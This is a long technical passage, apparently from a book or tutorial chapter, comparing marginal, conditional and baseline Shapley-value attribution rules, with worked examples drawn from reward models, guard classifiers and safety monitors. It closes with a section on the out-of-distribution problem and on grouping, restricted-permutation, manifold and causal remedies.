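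The conditional share reflects the association between bullet points and the score, which the marginal share of zero does not reflect. Someone who knows only that a response has $x_2 = 2$ should expect a score of 1.6 instead of 0. Conversely, responses that score 2 have 1.6 standard deviations more bullet points than average. A developer who keeps only high-scoring responses will therefore end up with many bullet points, even though the reward model ignores them.

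Conditional shares can look odd when a response breaks the usual pattern. A response with many bullet points but only average length, at $(0,2)$, scores 0. The conditional rule gives bullet points 0.8 and length -0.8, because the response is shorter than expected for its number of bullet points. The marginal rule gives both features 0.

### How a duplicated feature changes the split

The developer now adds a third column, the number of list markers, which always equals the number of bullet points. The reward model still uses only length, so the marginal shares are 2, 0 and 0, but the conditional shares all change.

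| Features listed | Length | Bullet points | List markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| length, bullet points | 1.2 | 0.8 | not listed |
| length, bullet points, list markers | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two copies have equal shares, but together they now have 1.07 instead of 0.8. This is more than the share of length, the only feature that affects the score. Length adds 2 if it arrives before both copies and 0.4 otherwise, and it now arrives first in a third of the orders instead of half. With $k$ copies, its share is $0.4 + 1.6/(k+1)$, which falls to 0.56 with nine copies.

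In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive the general formulas for this effect. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could get different numbers because one lists a proxy for a sensitive feature and the other doesn't.

Aas and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features and reporting the sum of the shares in each group, which is easier to read. In this example, though, the sum would still be 1.07. Treating the two columns as one player before computing the shares brings it back to 0.8.

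Kumar and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal to count only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. If we treat list markers as an effect of bullet points, list markers receive zero, but bullet points receive the full 1.07. This approach also requires knowing the causal order, and they consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation. Some researchers still think causal knowledge is necessary. *cc-Shapley* (2026) asserts in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal context".

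### The case for the marginal rule

The dispute began with a mismatch between SHAP's theory and its software. Lundberg and Lee defined their value function with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so their software assumed that features were independent and computed marginal averages instead. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal averages were the correct choice and that the conditional definition was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

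Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that a response is long, we also learn that it probably has many bullet points. If we type a larger number into the length column and leave everything else alone, we learn nothing about bullet points. Explaining a model means finding out how its inputs affect its output, and for this we need to set them. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ marks a value that someone has set,

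$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

which is the marginal value function. One might object that nobody knows whether length causes bullet points or the other way round. Janzing and colleagues avoid this difficulty by separating the properties of the real object from the numbers that enter the model. Setting one of those numbers doesn't affect the others, even if the corresponding properties cause one another in the world. The only causal claim they need is that a model's inputs cause its output.

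In a simple example, two binary features are always equal, each value has probability one half, and the model is $f = x_1$. When both features are 1, the conditional rule gives the unused second feature a share of 0.25, while the marginal rule gives it zero. The conditional result is consistent with the null player property, which requires a zero share only for features that never change the value function $v$. Under the conditional rule, the second feature does change $v$. The property that made Shapley values attractive therefore does not guarantee a zero share for a feature the model ignores.

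Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero shares to the other seven.

They also showed that applying the conditional rule directly to a finite collection can give all the features equal shares, regardless of the model. Suppose every feature of the input has a value that no other example shares. Once any feature is present, the only matching example is the input itself, so the value function jumps to $f(x)$. The first feature to arrive therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders makes the shares equal. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Text has the same problem without added noise, because a whole sentence rarely appears twice in a collection. Applying the conditional rule to text therefore requires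 some way to generalise from similar examples, and the result depends on the method.

Conditional shares are linear if the players and the background distribution stay the same, meaning that the shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of their shares. Sundararajan and Najmi object that linearity can fail, but their example changes the players. Each model has only one feature as a player when it is explained separately, while the combined model has two. If both features are players throughout, then at the point the paper explains, each feature receives 11.25 for the first model, 2 for the second and 13.25 for their sum. A developer can therefore subtract the conditional shares of two responses to explain a preference, provided that the players and the background distribution are the same for both.

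Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline rule. They prove that it is the only method satisfying certain requirements stated for the model itself, including zero credit for unused features. The analyst can also choose the baseline to suit what the reader cares about. For example, someone who was refused a loan can't become younger, so the analyst can set the baseline age to the applicant's own, which gives age zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the marginal rule as an alternative when no single baseline is compelling.

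Defenders of the conditional rule reply that an auditor sometimes wants to give credit to features the model doesn't use. A lender might never record race but use postcodes that reveal it. A guard classifier might have no input for dialect but flag slang that is common in one dialect. Dialect's marginal share would be zero because the classifier doesn't take it as an input, but its conditional share could reveal the problem. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes conditional shares as reflecting the information a feature carries rather than its place in the model's formula.

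A conditional share doesn't distinguish a proxy that harms someone from a harmless correlated feature. Bullet points received a share of 0.8 only because they correlate with length.

### The case for the conditional rule

Aas and colleagues argue that if $v(S)$ is supposed to stand for the score when we know only $x_S$, it should be our best guess at that score. The conditional average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess. On this view, the marginal rule discards useful information, since it fills in an average length for a response that we know has many bullet points.

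Frye and colleagues argue that an explanation should not depend on how models differ on inputs that never occur in real data. Suppose the developer measures length twice, as $x_1$ and $x_1'$, and the two measurements are always equal. Any given real response gets the same score from all three models below. The response to explain has a length of 2.

| Model | Marginal shares of $x_1$ and $x_1'$ | Conditional shares |
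|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1'$ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_1'$ | 6 and -4 | 1 and 1 |

The conditional rule only scores inputs that could occur in the data, where the three models agree, so it must give all three the same explanation. The marginal rule combines one response's $x_1$ with another's $x_1'$, producing inputs on which the models disagree. Preference data can't determine which of the three models training will produce, much as it can't determine a prompt word's share of the reward. A marginal share may therefore depend on which model training happened to produce.

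A marginal share of zero may also reflect a deliberate disguise. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal share of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional shares of the two networks were similar. Since other inputs carry information about sex, a network can stop using sex directly without changing how it treats men and women.

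The marginal rule has a good defense. The models in the table are different functions, and they will give different scores on inputs where the two measurements disagree. A language model in training might find a way to raise one measurement without the other, perhaps by using very short words if one counts words and the other counts characters. The model $3x_1 - 2x_1'$ would reward this heavily, and the conditional shares would not have shown the danger. In the census example, the marginal share of sex also correctly described the second network's formula, but it would be a mistake to read it as proof that the network was fair.

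A more serious objection to both the marginal and baseline rules is that their mixed inputs can be so unrealistic that the model's scores on them mean very little.

Conditional shares have a clear meaning when a model $f$ has learned the true probability of an outcome. The conditional value of $S$ is then the probability of the outcome given only $x_S$, so the shares describe how informative each feature is. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use, predicting whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 models, one for each subset of the ten drugs, and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional shares of a single model trained on all ten drugs, but not with the marginal shares. This is good evidence that the conditional rule measures the predictive value of features,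 but someone explaining a flawed reward model may want to know where the model departs from the data.

Simulations have not settled which rule to use. Aas and colleagues found the marginal rule less accurate than their conditional estimates once the correlation between features exceeded about 0.05. In one test with ten features, the average error was 1.18 for the marginal rule and 0.20 for their best method. Janzing and colleagues found larger errors for the conditional rule. Both teams tested linear models with normally distributed features, but Aas and colleagues measured errors against the true conditional shares, while Janzing and colleagues measured them against $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the marginal share. Each team therefore assumed the answer to the question in dispute. The experiments show how well the software computes a given quantity, and that the two quantities can differ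 greatly.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues proposed settling the dispute by choosing the rule that suits the purpose of the explanation. Marginal shares are "true to the model" because they describe how a particular model uses its inputs, while conditional shares are "true to the data" because they also reflect how the inputs are related in the world. They tested the proposal on one task suited to each rule.

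For the first task, they trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict the log-odds that a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their shares, then set as many as ten features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded the fall in predicted risk. Following the marginal ranking reduced the risk much more than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal share, so no other ranking can do better on this test. The result confirms that marginal shares are the right ones for predicting the effect of changing one input at a time, though real applicants might find it hard to change their income without changing anything else.

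The second task was to find genes that affect the response to a drug. The researchers used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by their conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal shares, because the conditional rule also gave credit to relevant genes that the model had ignored. This is stronger evidence, since neither rule was used to choose the 40 genes. However, the researchers got a similar benefit from the marginal rule when they used a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

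An explanation that is true to the data can give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. When they included body mass index as a player but not as a model input, the conditional rule gave it credit and reduced the importance of the other features. They suggest using this to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, but acknowledge that simpler methods such as correlation analysis could do so too.

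For reward models, marginal attribution suits a developer who wants to know what the model rewards, while conditional attribution suits a researcher who wants to know which properties go with answers that people prefer. But conditional shares can't show whether labelers like bullet points or only like the long answers that contain them.

### Objections to both rules

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. The conditional rule requires estimating how all the features are related, with a different distribution for every coalition, and its shares depend on which redundant features the analyst lists. The marginal rule avoids both problems but tests the model on inputs that don't occur in its training data. For instance, if a model's third feature is the product of the first two, replacing it almost always produces an impossible input.

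Chen and colleagues reply that the two rules have different meanings, so having both is not a flaw in the Shapley value. I don't see an equally easy answer to the objections that apply even when features are independent and the rules agree.

When a model multiplies features, Shapley values can show that it needed all of them without reflecting their sizes. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a product of independent features that each average 0. The value function is 0 until every feature is present, so each feature receives an equal share of the score. With two features, $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the score is 1 and each feature receives 0.5, although the first is a hundred times larger than the second.

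A large positive Shapley value can mislead a writer who treats it as advice to increase the feature. Suppose a reward model scores standardised length as $2 - (x-1)^2$, so that it prefers answers one standard deviation longer than average. The average score over all responses is 0. An answer with the ideal length scores 2, and length, as the only feature, receives a Shapley value of 2. A writer who sees this value might make the answer longer, which would lower the score.

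Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values under either rule explain why the score differs from the average score. There may be no real input with the average score, and people usually want to know why one outcome occurred instead of another specific one. The baseline rule partly meets this objection when the baseline is a real alternative, like Chen and Guo's reference sentence, but it still averages over many mixtures of the two inputs, most of which nobody would consider as a course of action.

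### Translating the rules to text

In text, deleting the absent parts or replacing them with blanks or a mask token are all baseline rules, because they handle the gap the same way every time. SCAR, a method that uses Shapley values as training rewards, uses blanks. All three rules take little compute because each coalition needs only one run of the model, but they are not interchangeable. Deletion joins words that were apart in the original text, and a blank or mask token may be something the model has rarely seen.

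To approximate the marginal rule, the analyst can fill the gaps with sentences from unrelated responses and average the scores over many replacements. In the answer about cooking pasta in Denver, the sentence about lower air pressure might follow a remark about the French Revolution. The analyst has to choose how unrelated the responses should be. Sentences from other answers to the same question stay on topic, but the analyst still picks them without regard to which sentences of this answer are present.

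To approximate the conditional rule, the analyst can ask a language model to fill in the missing text from the remaining text alone, then average the scores over several versions. The language model must not see the removed text. The approximation is accurate only to the extent that the language model's writing matches the background distribution, so a model that writes more politely than real users would change the shares.

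A hypothetical guard classifier shows how much the choice between marginal and conditional matters. It adds 6 points to the log-odds of harm if a message contains the word "bomb", and ignores everything else. The message is "Which detonator is most reliable? I need it for a bomb." The two sentences are the players. Suppose the word can appear only in the second sentence. It appears in 1% of random second sentences, and in half of those that a language model writes after seeing the detonator question.

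| Present | Deletion (baseline) | Random text (marginal) | Rewritten gaps (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither sentence | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| detonator sentence | 0 | 0.06 | 3 |
| bomb sentence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Share of detonator sentence** | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| **Share of bomb sentence** | 6 | 5.94 | 4.47 |

Deletion and random text both show that the classifier relies on a single word. Rewriting makes the classifier appear to understand the question about detonators too, because the language model used its own understanding of that question to fill the gap. The conditional rule is therefore a poor choice here for a developer looking for shortcuts in the classifier. For someone who wants to know which messages the classifier is likely to flag, though, the detonator question is useful evidence.

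Probes are simpler because their inputs are already numbers. Replacing absent activations with zeros or averages is a baseline rule, and replacing them with activations recorded from other texts is the marginal rule. For the log-odds of a linear probe, the marginal Shapley value of activation $h_i$ is $w_i(h_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ is its average, so computing it requires no sampling.

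### Which rule fits which question

| Question | Rule | How to fill the gaps in text |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this response score differently from that particular one? | Baseline | Use the other response's content |
| What does the score owe to this passage, compared with leaving it out? | Baseline | Delete the passage |
| Which features does this model use? | Marginal | Use text from unrelated responses |
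| How would the score change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same? | Marginal for a linear model; otherwise make the change and score the result | Edit that feature alone |
| What score should I expect if I know only this part? | Conditional | Have a language model rewrite the rest |
| Could the model be treating a group differently through proxies? | Conditional, with group membership as a player | Use realistic text from members of the group |
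| Which features predict the outcome in the data? | Conditional, if the model predicts well | Have a language model rewrite the rest |

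## What goes wrong when the model is scored on unrealistic inputs

When features are correlated, the marginal rule often creates an input that no writer or user would produce. The model still returns a score for it, and that score goes into the Shapley values like any other.

### How independent filling creates impossible inputs

The response from the previous section is two standard deviations above average in both length and bullet points, which have a correlation of 0.8. To score the bullet points alone, the marginal rule keeps the bullet count and draws a length from all responses. In standardized units, real responses with that many bullet points have a mean length of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Fewer than one in 700 of them has a length below -0.2, three standard deviations below that mean, but 42% of the lengths drawn by the marginal rule do. If the correlation were 0.95,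 83% of the draws would be at least three standard deviations below the mean for real responses with that many bullet points.

Some combinations of inputs are impossible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. The marginal rule can create licence holders under 16. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

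The problem is worse for text, because almost every score in the calculation comes from a passage that nobody wrote. A response of ten sentences has 1,024 coalitions, and all but two of them mix its sentences with sentences from elsewhere.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a developer records whether each response has numbered citations ($x_1$) and whether it ends with a reference list ($x_2$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the data, half of the responses have both and half have neither. The reward model scores the first group $f(1,1) = 1$ and the second $f(0,0) = 0$. It would score a response with citations but no list $f(1,0) = a$, and one with a list but no citations $f(0,1) = b$.

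The response to explain has both properties. Its marginal values are

$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(1,1) = \tfrac{1+a}{2}, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac{1+b}{2}, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

Averaging over the two orders gives the share of the citations:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{1+a}{2} - \tfrac12\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[1 - \tfrac{1+b}{2}\Big] = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{a-b}{4}$$

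The shares must add up to $\tfrac12$, so the list receives $\phi_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac{a-b}{4}$. The conditional rule uses only real responses, and every real response with one property also has the other, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$. Neither $a$ nor $b$ enters the calculation, and each property receives $\tfrac14$.

The four models below give the same score to every response in the data.

| $a$ (citations only) | $b$ (list only) | Marginal shares of citations and list | Conditional shares |
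|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 5 | -5 | 2.75 and -2.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The first two models each use a single property, and the marginal shares show which one. In the third row, the reference list appears to lower the response's score by more than two points, even though every real response with a list outscores every real response without one. The model in the last row gives 100 points to a response with only one of the two properties, but its marginal shares look ordinary because they depend only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. Ordinary marginal shares are therefore no evidence that a model behaves reasonably on mixed inputs.

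The baseline rule depends even more on the model's scores for mixed inputs. If the baseline is a response with neither property, the two middle coalitions are scored only on mixed inputs, and the shares are $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{a-b}{2}$ and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{a-b}{2}$. For the third model, they are 5.5 and -4.5.

### Why training leaves these scores open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss on the training examples. None of these examples has citations without a list, so changing $a$ does not affect the loss. The value of $a$ depends instead on the type of model, its starting weights and any bias the training method has toward simple solutions.

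Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how different types of model behave where they have no training data. They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records how much worse the predictions become. The marginal rule creates the same kind of input whenever exactly one feature is absent.

In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch set the outcome to $x_1$ plus a little noise, so $x_2$ had no effect. Each dataset contained 200 points, and the two features had a correlation of 0.9, so the points lay along the diagonal of a square and left two corners empty. They trained 100 random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Where there was data, the forests' predictions did not depend on $x_2$. In an empty corner, each tree's prediction came from the data at one end of the diagonal or the other,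 and the average over trees varied with both features. Shuffling $x_2$ moved many points into those corners, which made $x_2$ look important.

Neural networks had a different problem. The researchers trained 100 of them on the same kind of data, and the networks disagreed more as the inputs moved further from that data. An attribution based on inputs far from the training data therefore depends on which network the developer happened to train.

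A larger simulation had ten features and 2,000 observations. Two correlated features had the same true coefficient as three independent ones, but permutation importance for forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. When the correlation was weak, larger datasets removed the error. Linear regression ranked the features correctly at both correlations tested, but the true relationship was linear, so the regression also extrapolated correctly.

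These experiments didn't compute Shapley values, but those values rely on the same altered inputs. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) give the same warning about Shapley values that treat correlated features as independent. Borgonovo and colleagues likewise argue that SHAP is exposed to this problem because it uses the same operations as partial dependence, which sets a feature to one value in every example and averages the predictions.

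*Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the later journal version of the permutation work, gives the requirement for a solution in its subtitle: "variable importance requires at least one more model". The extra model can be a predictor trained without the feature, or a model of how the features occur together, which the conditional rule needs. Retraining is not much use for explaining a reward model already in service, because it would take a new model for every coalition, and the result would describe the data and the training method more than the reward model itself.

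### How far explanations can move when scores don't

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, turned this concern into theorems. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models and $X$ a random real input. For conditional Shapley values, they prove that

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\sum_i \big(\phi_i^f(X) - \phi_i^g(X)\big)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big(f(X) - g(X)\big)^2}$$

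If the scores of two reward models differ by a root-mean-square of 0.1 on real responses, their conditional shares differ by a root-mean-square of at most 0.1, counting all the features together.

No such limit holds in general for marginal shares. When the features are so dependent that mixing them produces impossible inputs, two models can agree on all real data and have different marginal shares, as in the table above. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the limit can also fail when mixing produces no impossible inputs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements of a response's length, each with an independent error of 0.01 standard deviations, and the model is $f = 10(x_1 - x_2)$. The measurements nearly cancel, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.14, but for a response one standard deviation longer than average, the marginal shares are about 10 and -10. If the errors shrink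 to 0.0001 and the coefficient grows from 10 to 100, the score's standard deviation falls to 0.014 while the shares grow to about 100 and -100.

The amount by which marginal shares can differ between two models is also limited, but the limit depends on how much the models differ on the mixed inputs as well as the real ones. If retraining a safety monitor changes its marginal shares a great deal but barely changes its scores on ordinary traffic, the shares may have changed because of inputs that the monitor never receives.

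Stability is only a modest point in favor of the conditional rule. A method that always split the score equally among the features would also be stable, but it would be uninformative. The theorem applies to exact conditional averages, which analysts can rarely compute, and Miroshnikov and colleagues knew of no rigorous error analysis for the usual approximations.

Explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated to mislead an auditor. Sarpong and Commey list such manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

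### Masked text

Replacing words with a mask token creates unfamiliar inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so a word's attribution is its score minus the mask's score. The training data never contained the mask, so its score depends largely on the random starting weights and other settings. Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that agree on every word, and both give "wonderful" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.9 and the other 0.2. The attribution for "wonderful" is then 0.08 for the first classifier and 0.78 for the second.

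Hase and colleagues accept that each number is accurate for its own classifier, since replacing the word with the mask did cause that change. They object that people expect an attribution to show what a model learned from data, but these numbers partly reflect the random seed.

They then compared five ways of removing tokens: deleting them, substituting the mask token, replacing their internal representation with zeros, hiding them from the model's attention mechanism, and averaging over replacements proposed by a language model. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered input was less like the model's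 training data.

Masking and hiding tokens worked best. Replacing tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking them, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them. The language model's replacements were often more than 10 points worse than the best method, but this is weak evidence against the conditional rule because accuracy is a poor test of such replacements. If the language model replaces "wonderful" with "terrible", the result is an ordinary film review with the opposite meaning, and a classifier that classifies it correctly will be marked wrong.

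To address this, Hase and colleagues also trained the model on altered inputs. They added a copy of every training example with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This reduced accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. In a test with BERT, it raised accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. The researchers don't claim to have eliminated the influence of the random seed, but the model's response to a mask now comes mostly from training data.

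Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea from the start of training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to restore masked tokens. They consider an attribution valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the attribution uses, and they criticise SHAP for using replacements that fail this condition. They are describing their own company's product, and they measure the effect of removing each token instead of computing Shapley values.

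Masked training of this kind would suit Shapley values well, because they need scores for texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens missing. If a developer draws the masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% for each text and masks each token independently at that rate, every number of surviving tokens is equally likely. Shapley values consider tokens added in random order, which also makes every coalition size equally likely, so the model would train on the same mix of inputs that the explanation uses.

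Most reward models, however, start from language models that predict the next token and have no mask token. Even a reward model built on a model like Steerling-8B would need masked responses in its preference training, because its new final layer would otherwise not be trained to score them.

Masked training also changes what the explanation means. A model trained to predict the labelers' verdict on a whole response from only part of it learns to account for what the missing text probably contained, as the conditional rule does. The shares therefore move towards conditional ones, and properties that merely accompany good answers start to receive credit.

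Retraining with masked words also changes the model. The guard classifier from the previous section flagged messages only for the word "bomb". If its developers retrained it with words masked, that word would often be missing, and the classifier might learn to use the question about detonators. The new classifier could be better, but its explanations would not reveal the old one's shortcut, so a developer who wants to audit a finished model can't solve the problem by retraining it.

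### When unusual inputs matter

Scores on unrealistic inputs can also be useful, for the reason the previous section gave in defense of the marginal rule. If citations without a list earn 5 points, a language model in training may learn to leave out the list. Only the marginal shares give any sign of this.

The penalty in the training objective discourages such drift without ruling it out. For the objective described earlier, the best possible language model satisfies

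$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a 5-point lead in score multiplies one response's odds against another by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In theory, that is enough to make some very strange responses common, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen a response that the language model has written at least once. An answer without its reference list might appear once in a thousand attempts and then quickly become common. A pasta recipe with a sentence about the French Revolution in the middle may never appear, in which case its score doesn't affect training.

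This weakens the extrapolation argument for the marginal rule. The unusual responses that matter are those the language model can reach through changes that raise the score. Random mixing produces mostly incoherent text and may miss the one combination that training would find. Averaging can also hide a problem that the mixed inputs do include, as in the model with $a = b = 100$.

Safety monitors receive stranger inputs than reward models because users can type whatever they like, including misspelled questions, fragments of code and messages that switch language halfway through. Someone trying to evade a monitor will also experiment until something works. Some of these inputs resemble the marginal rule's mixtures. For example, a harmful request buried in irrelevant paragraphs is close to what an analyst gets by keeping one sentence and filling the rest from unrelated messages. Inputs with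 text deleted resemble shorter messages that a user might send. But ordinary users can't normally insert a mask token, so a monitor's scores on masked inputs have little bearing on how it will perform.

A better way to take unusual inputs into account is to collect them. For a reward model, the background distribution could include responses sampled late in training. Suppose that a language model trained against the third reward model in the table now writes 40% of its responses with both properties, 40% with neither and 20% with citations only. The average score is 1.4. Responses with citations average 2.33, while those with a list still score 1. For a response with both properties, the conditional shares are

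$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2.33 - 1.4) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) \approx 0.47, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 1.4) + \tfrac12(1 - 2.33) \approx -0.87$$

The conditional rule now shows that the list lowers the score, because the data contains responses without a list. The marginal shares on the same data are 2.2 and -2.6, and they still depend on $b$, the score of a kind of response that nobody has produced.

A developer who already suspects a particular combination does not need attribution. They can write a few responses with citations and no list, then score them to get $a$ directly.

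### Comparing the remedies

The table shows each proposed remedy applied to the third model, where $a = 5$ and $b = -5$. It uses the original data, in which half of the responses have both properties and half have neither.

| Method | Share of citations | Share of list |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rule, from neither property | 5.5 | -4.5 |
| Marginal rule | 2.75 | -2.25 |
| Conditional rule | 0.25 | 0.25 |
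| Both properties as one player | 0.5 together | |
| Manifold-restricted value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint-baseline value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal Shapley value, citations cause list | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley value, list causes citations | 0 | 0.5 |

Grouping is the simplest remedy. If citations and list form one player, there are only two coalitions, with values of $\tfrac12$ and 1, so the pair receives $\tfrac12$ under both the marginal and conditional rules. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more generally that if the groups are independent of one another, the two rules agree on each group's value for any model. They form groups by clustering features with a measure that detects nonlinear as well as linear dependence.

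Grouping features hides which of them is responsible for the group's share. Splitting that share among them brings back the original problem, because the analyst again has to separate features that never occur separately. Grouping also works much better for a table of measured properties than for text. The sentences of a coherent answer all depend on one another, so the only independent group may be the entire answer.

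Borgonovo and colleagues instead restrict the shuffling. They convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert back. In their example with two features correlated at 0.95, ordinary shuffling put points in regions with no data, while their method kept the new points among the old ones. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the relationship between the features fits a Gaussian copula, a particular family of distributions. Another of their methods changes a feature only within a narrow interval around its actual value, such as from 12 bullet points to 11.

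These methods measure something different from Shapley values. Restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the information in the others. In our example, the citations are perfectly predictable from the list, so there are no prediction errors to shuffle and citations get an importance of zero. The list also gets zero for the same reason, although the two together account for every difference in score. Conditional Shapley values avoid this result because they also count what each feature adds when it is included first.

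A manifold-restricted value function is a compromise between the marginal and conditional rules. The "manifold" is the region of realistic inputs. The analyst fills gaps independently, as in the marginal rule, but discards any result outside this region:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \text{ is realistic}\big]$$

In the citation example, this leaves only responses with both properties once either is present, so it gives the same result as the conditional rule. The two can differ when several replacements are realistic but not equally common. Suppose responses have 100, 200 or 300 words, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. None of the 100-word responses have bullet points, a third of the 200-word responses do, and all of the 300-word responses do. The score is the length in hundreds of words, and the response to explain has 300 words and includes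 bullet points.

| | Marginal | Manifold-restricted | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of bullet points alone | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Share of bullet points | 0 | 0.3 | 0.425 |
| Share of length | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.675 |

The restriction excludes the impossible short response with bullet points, but then treats the other two lengths as equally likely because they are equally common overall. This is partway to the conditional rule, and it gives bullet points part of the same undeserved credit. Someone also has to decide which inputs count as realistic. A licence holder under 16 clearly doesn't, but a slightly awkward paragraph is much harder to classify.

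The joint-baseline value function keeps every mixed input but multiplies its score by its probability in the data:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $b_{\bar S}$ is the baseline content for the absent features. Impossible inputs have zero probability, so their scores drop out, which is why $a$ and $b$ have no effect in the table. But the shares now add up to a difference in score times probability, which is hard to interpret and depends on where zero falls on the score scale. Suppose responses with both properties make up 30% of the data and responses with neither make up 70%. The shares are then 0.15 each. If we add 10 to every score, which changes no preference, the total becomes $11 \times 0.3 - 10 \times 0.7 = -3.7$ and each share becomes -1.85. Preference data doesn't determine where a reward model's zero falls, so I would not use this method on raw rewards. Longer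 texts also generally have much lower probabilities, so the method would give more weight to coalitions with more text deleted.

Causal Shapley values, as Rozenfeld describes them for two features, count only the ordering that puts the cause before its effect, like the proposal that Kumar and colleagues discussed. If writers add a reference list because they have used citations, the citations receive $\tfrac12$ and the list receives nothing. If the list is the cause instead, it receives $\tfrac12$ and the citations receive nothing. The calculation uses conditional averages, so $a$ and $b$ don't affect the shares.

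Rozenfeld shows that the average of these two causal answers equals the conditional Shapley value for any model with two features. He concludes that the conditional rule is unsound because it treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once. The criticism is strongest when a third factor causes both features. For example, medical questions might lead writers to include both citations and a list. Neither property then causes the other, so neither causal answer is right.

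He therefore prefers the marginal rule and treats extrapolation as a practical problem that can often be at least partly fixed, though he leaves the details to later work. I think this underrates the problem. More responses with both properties or neither, however many, would not determine $a$ and $b$. To make them meaningful, the developer would have to write responses with only citations or only a list, ask labelers to compare them with ordinary ones, and train the reward model on the results.

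## Computing the values and their error

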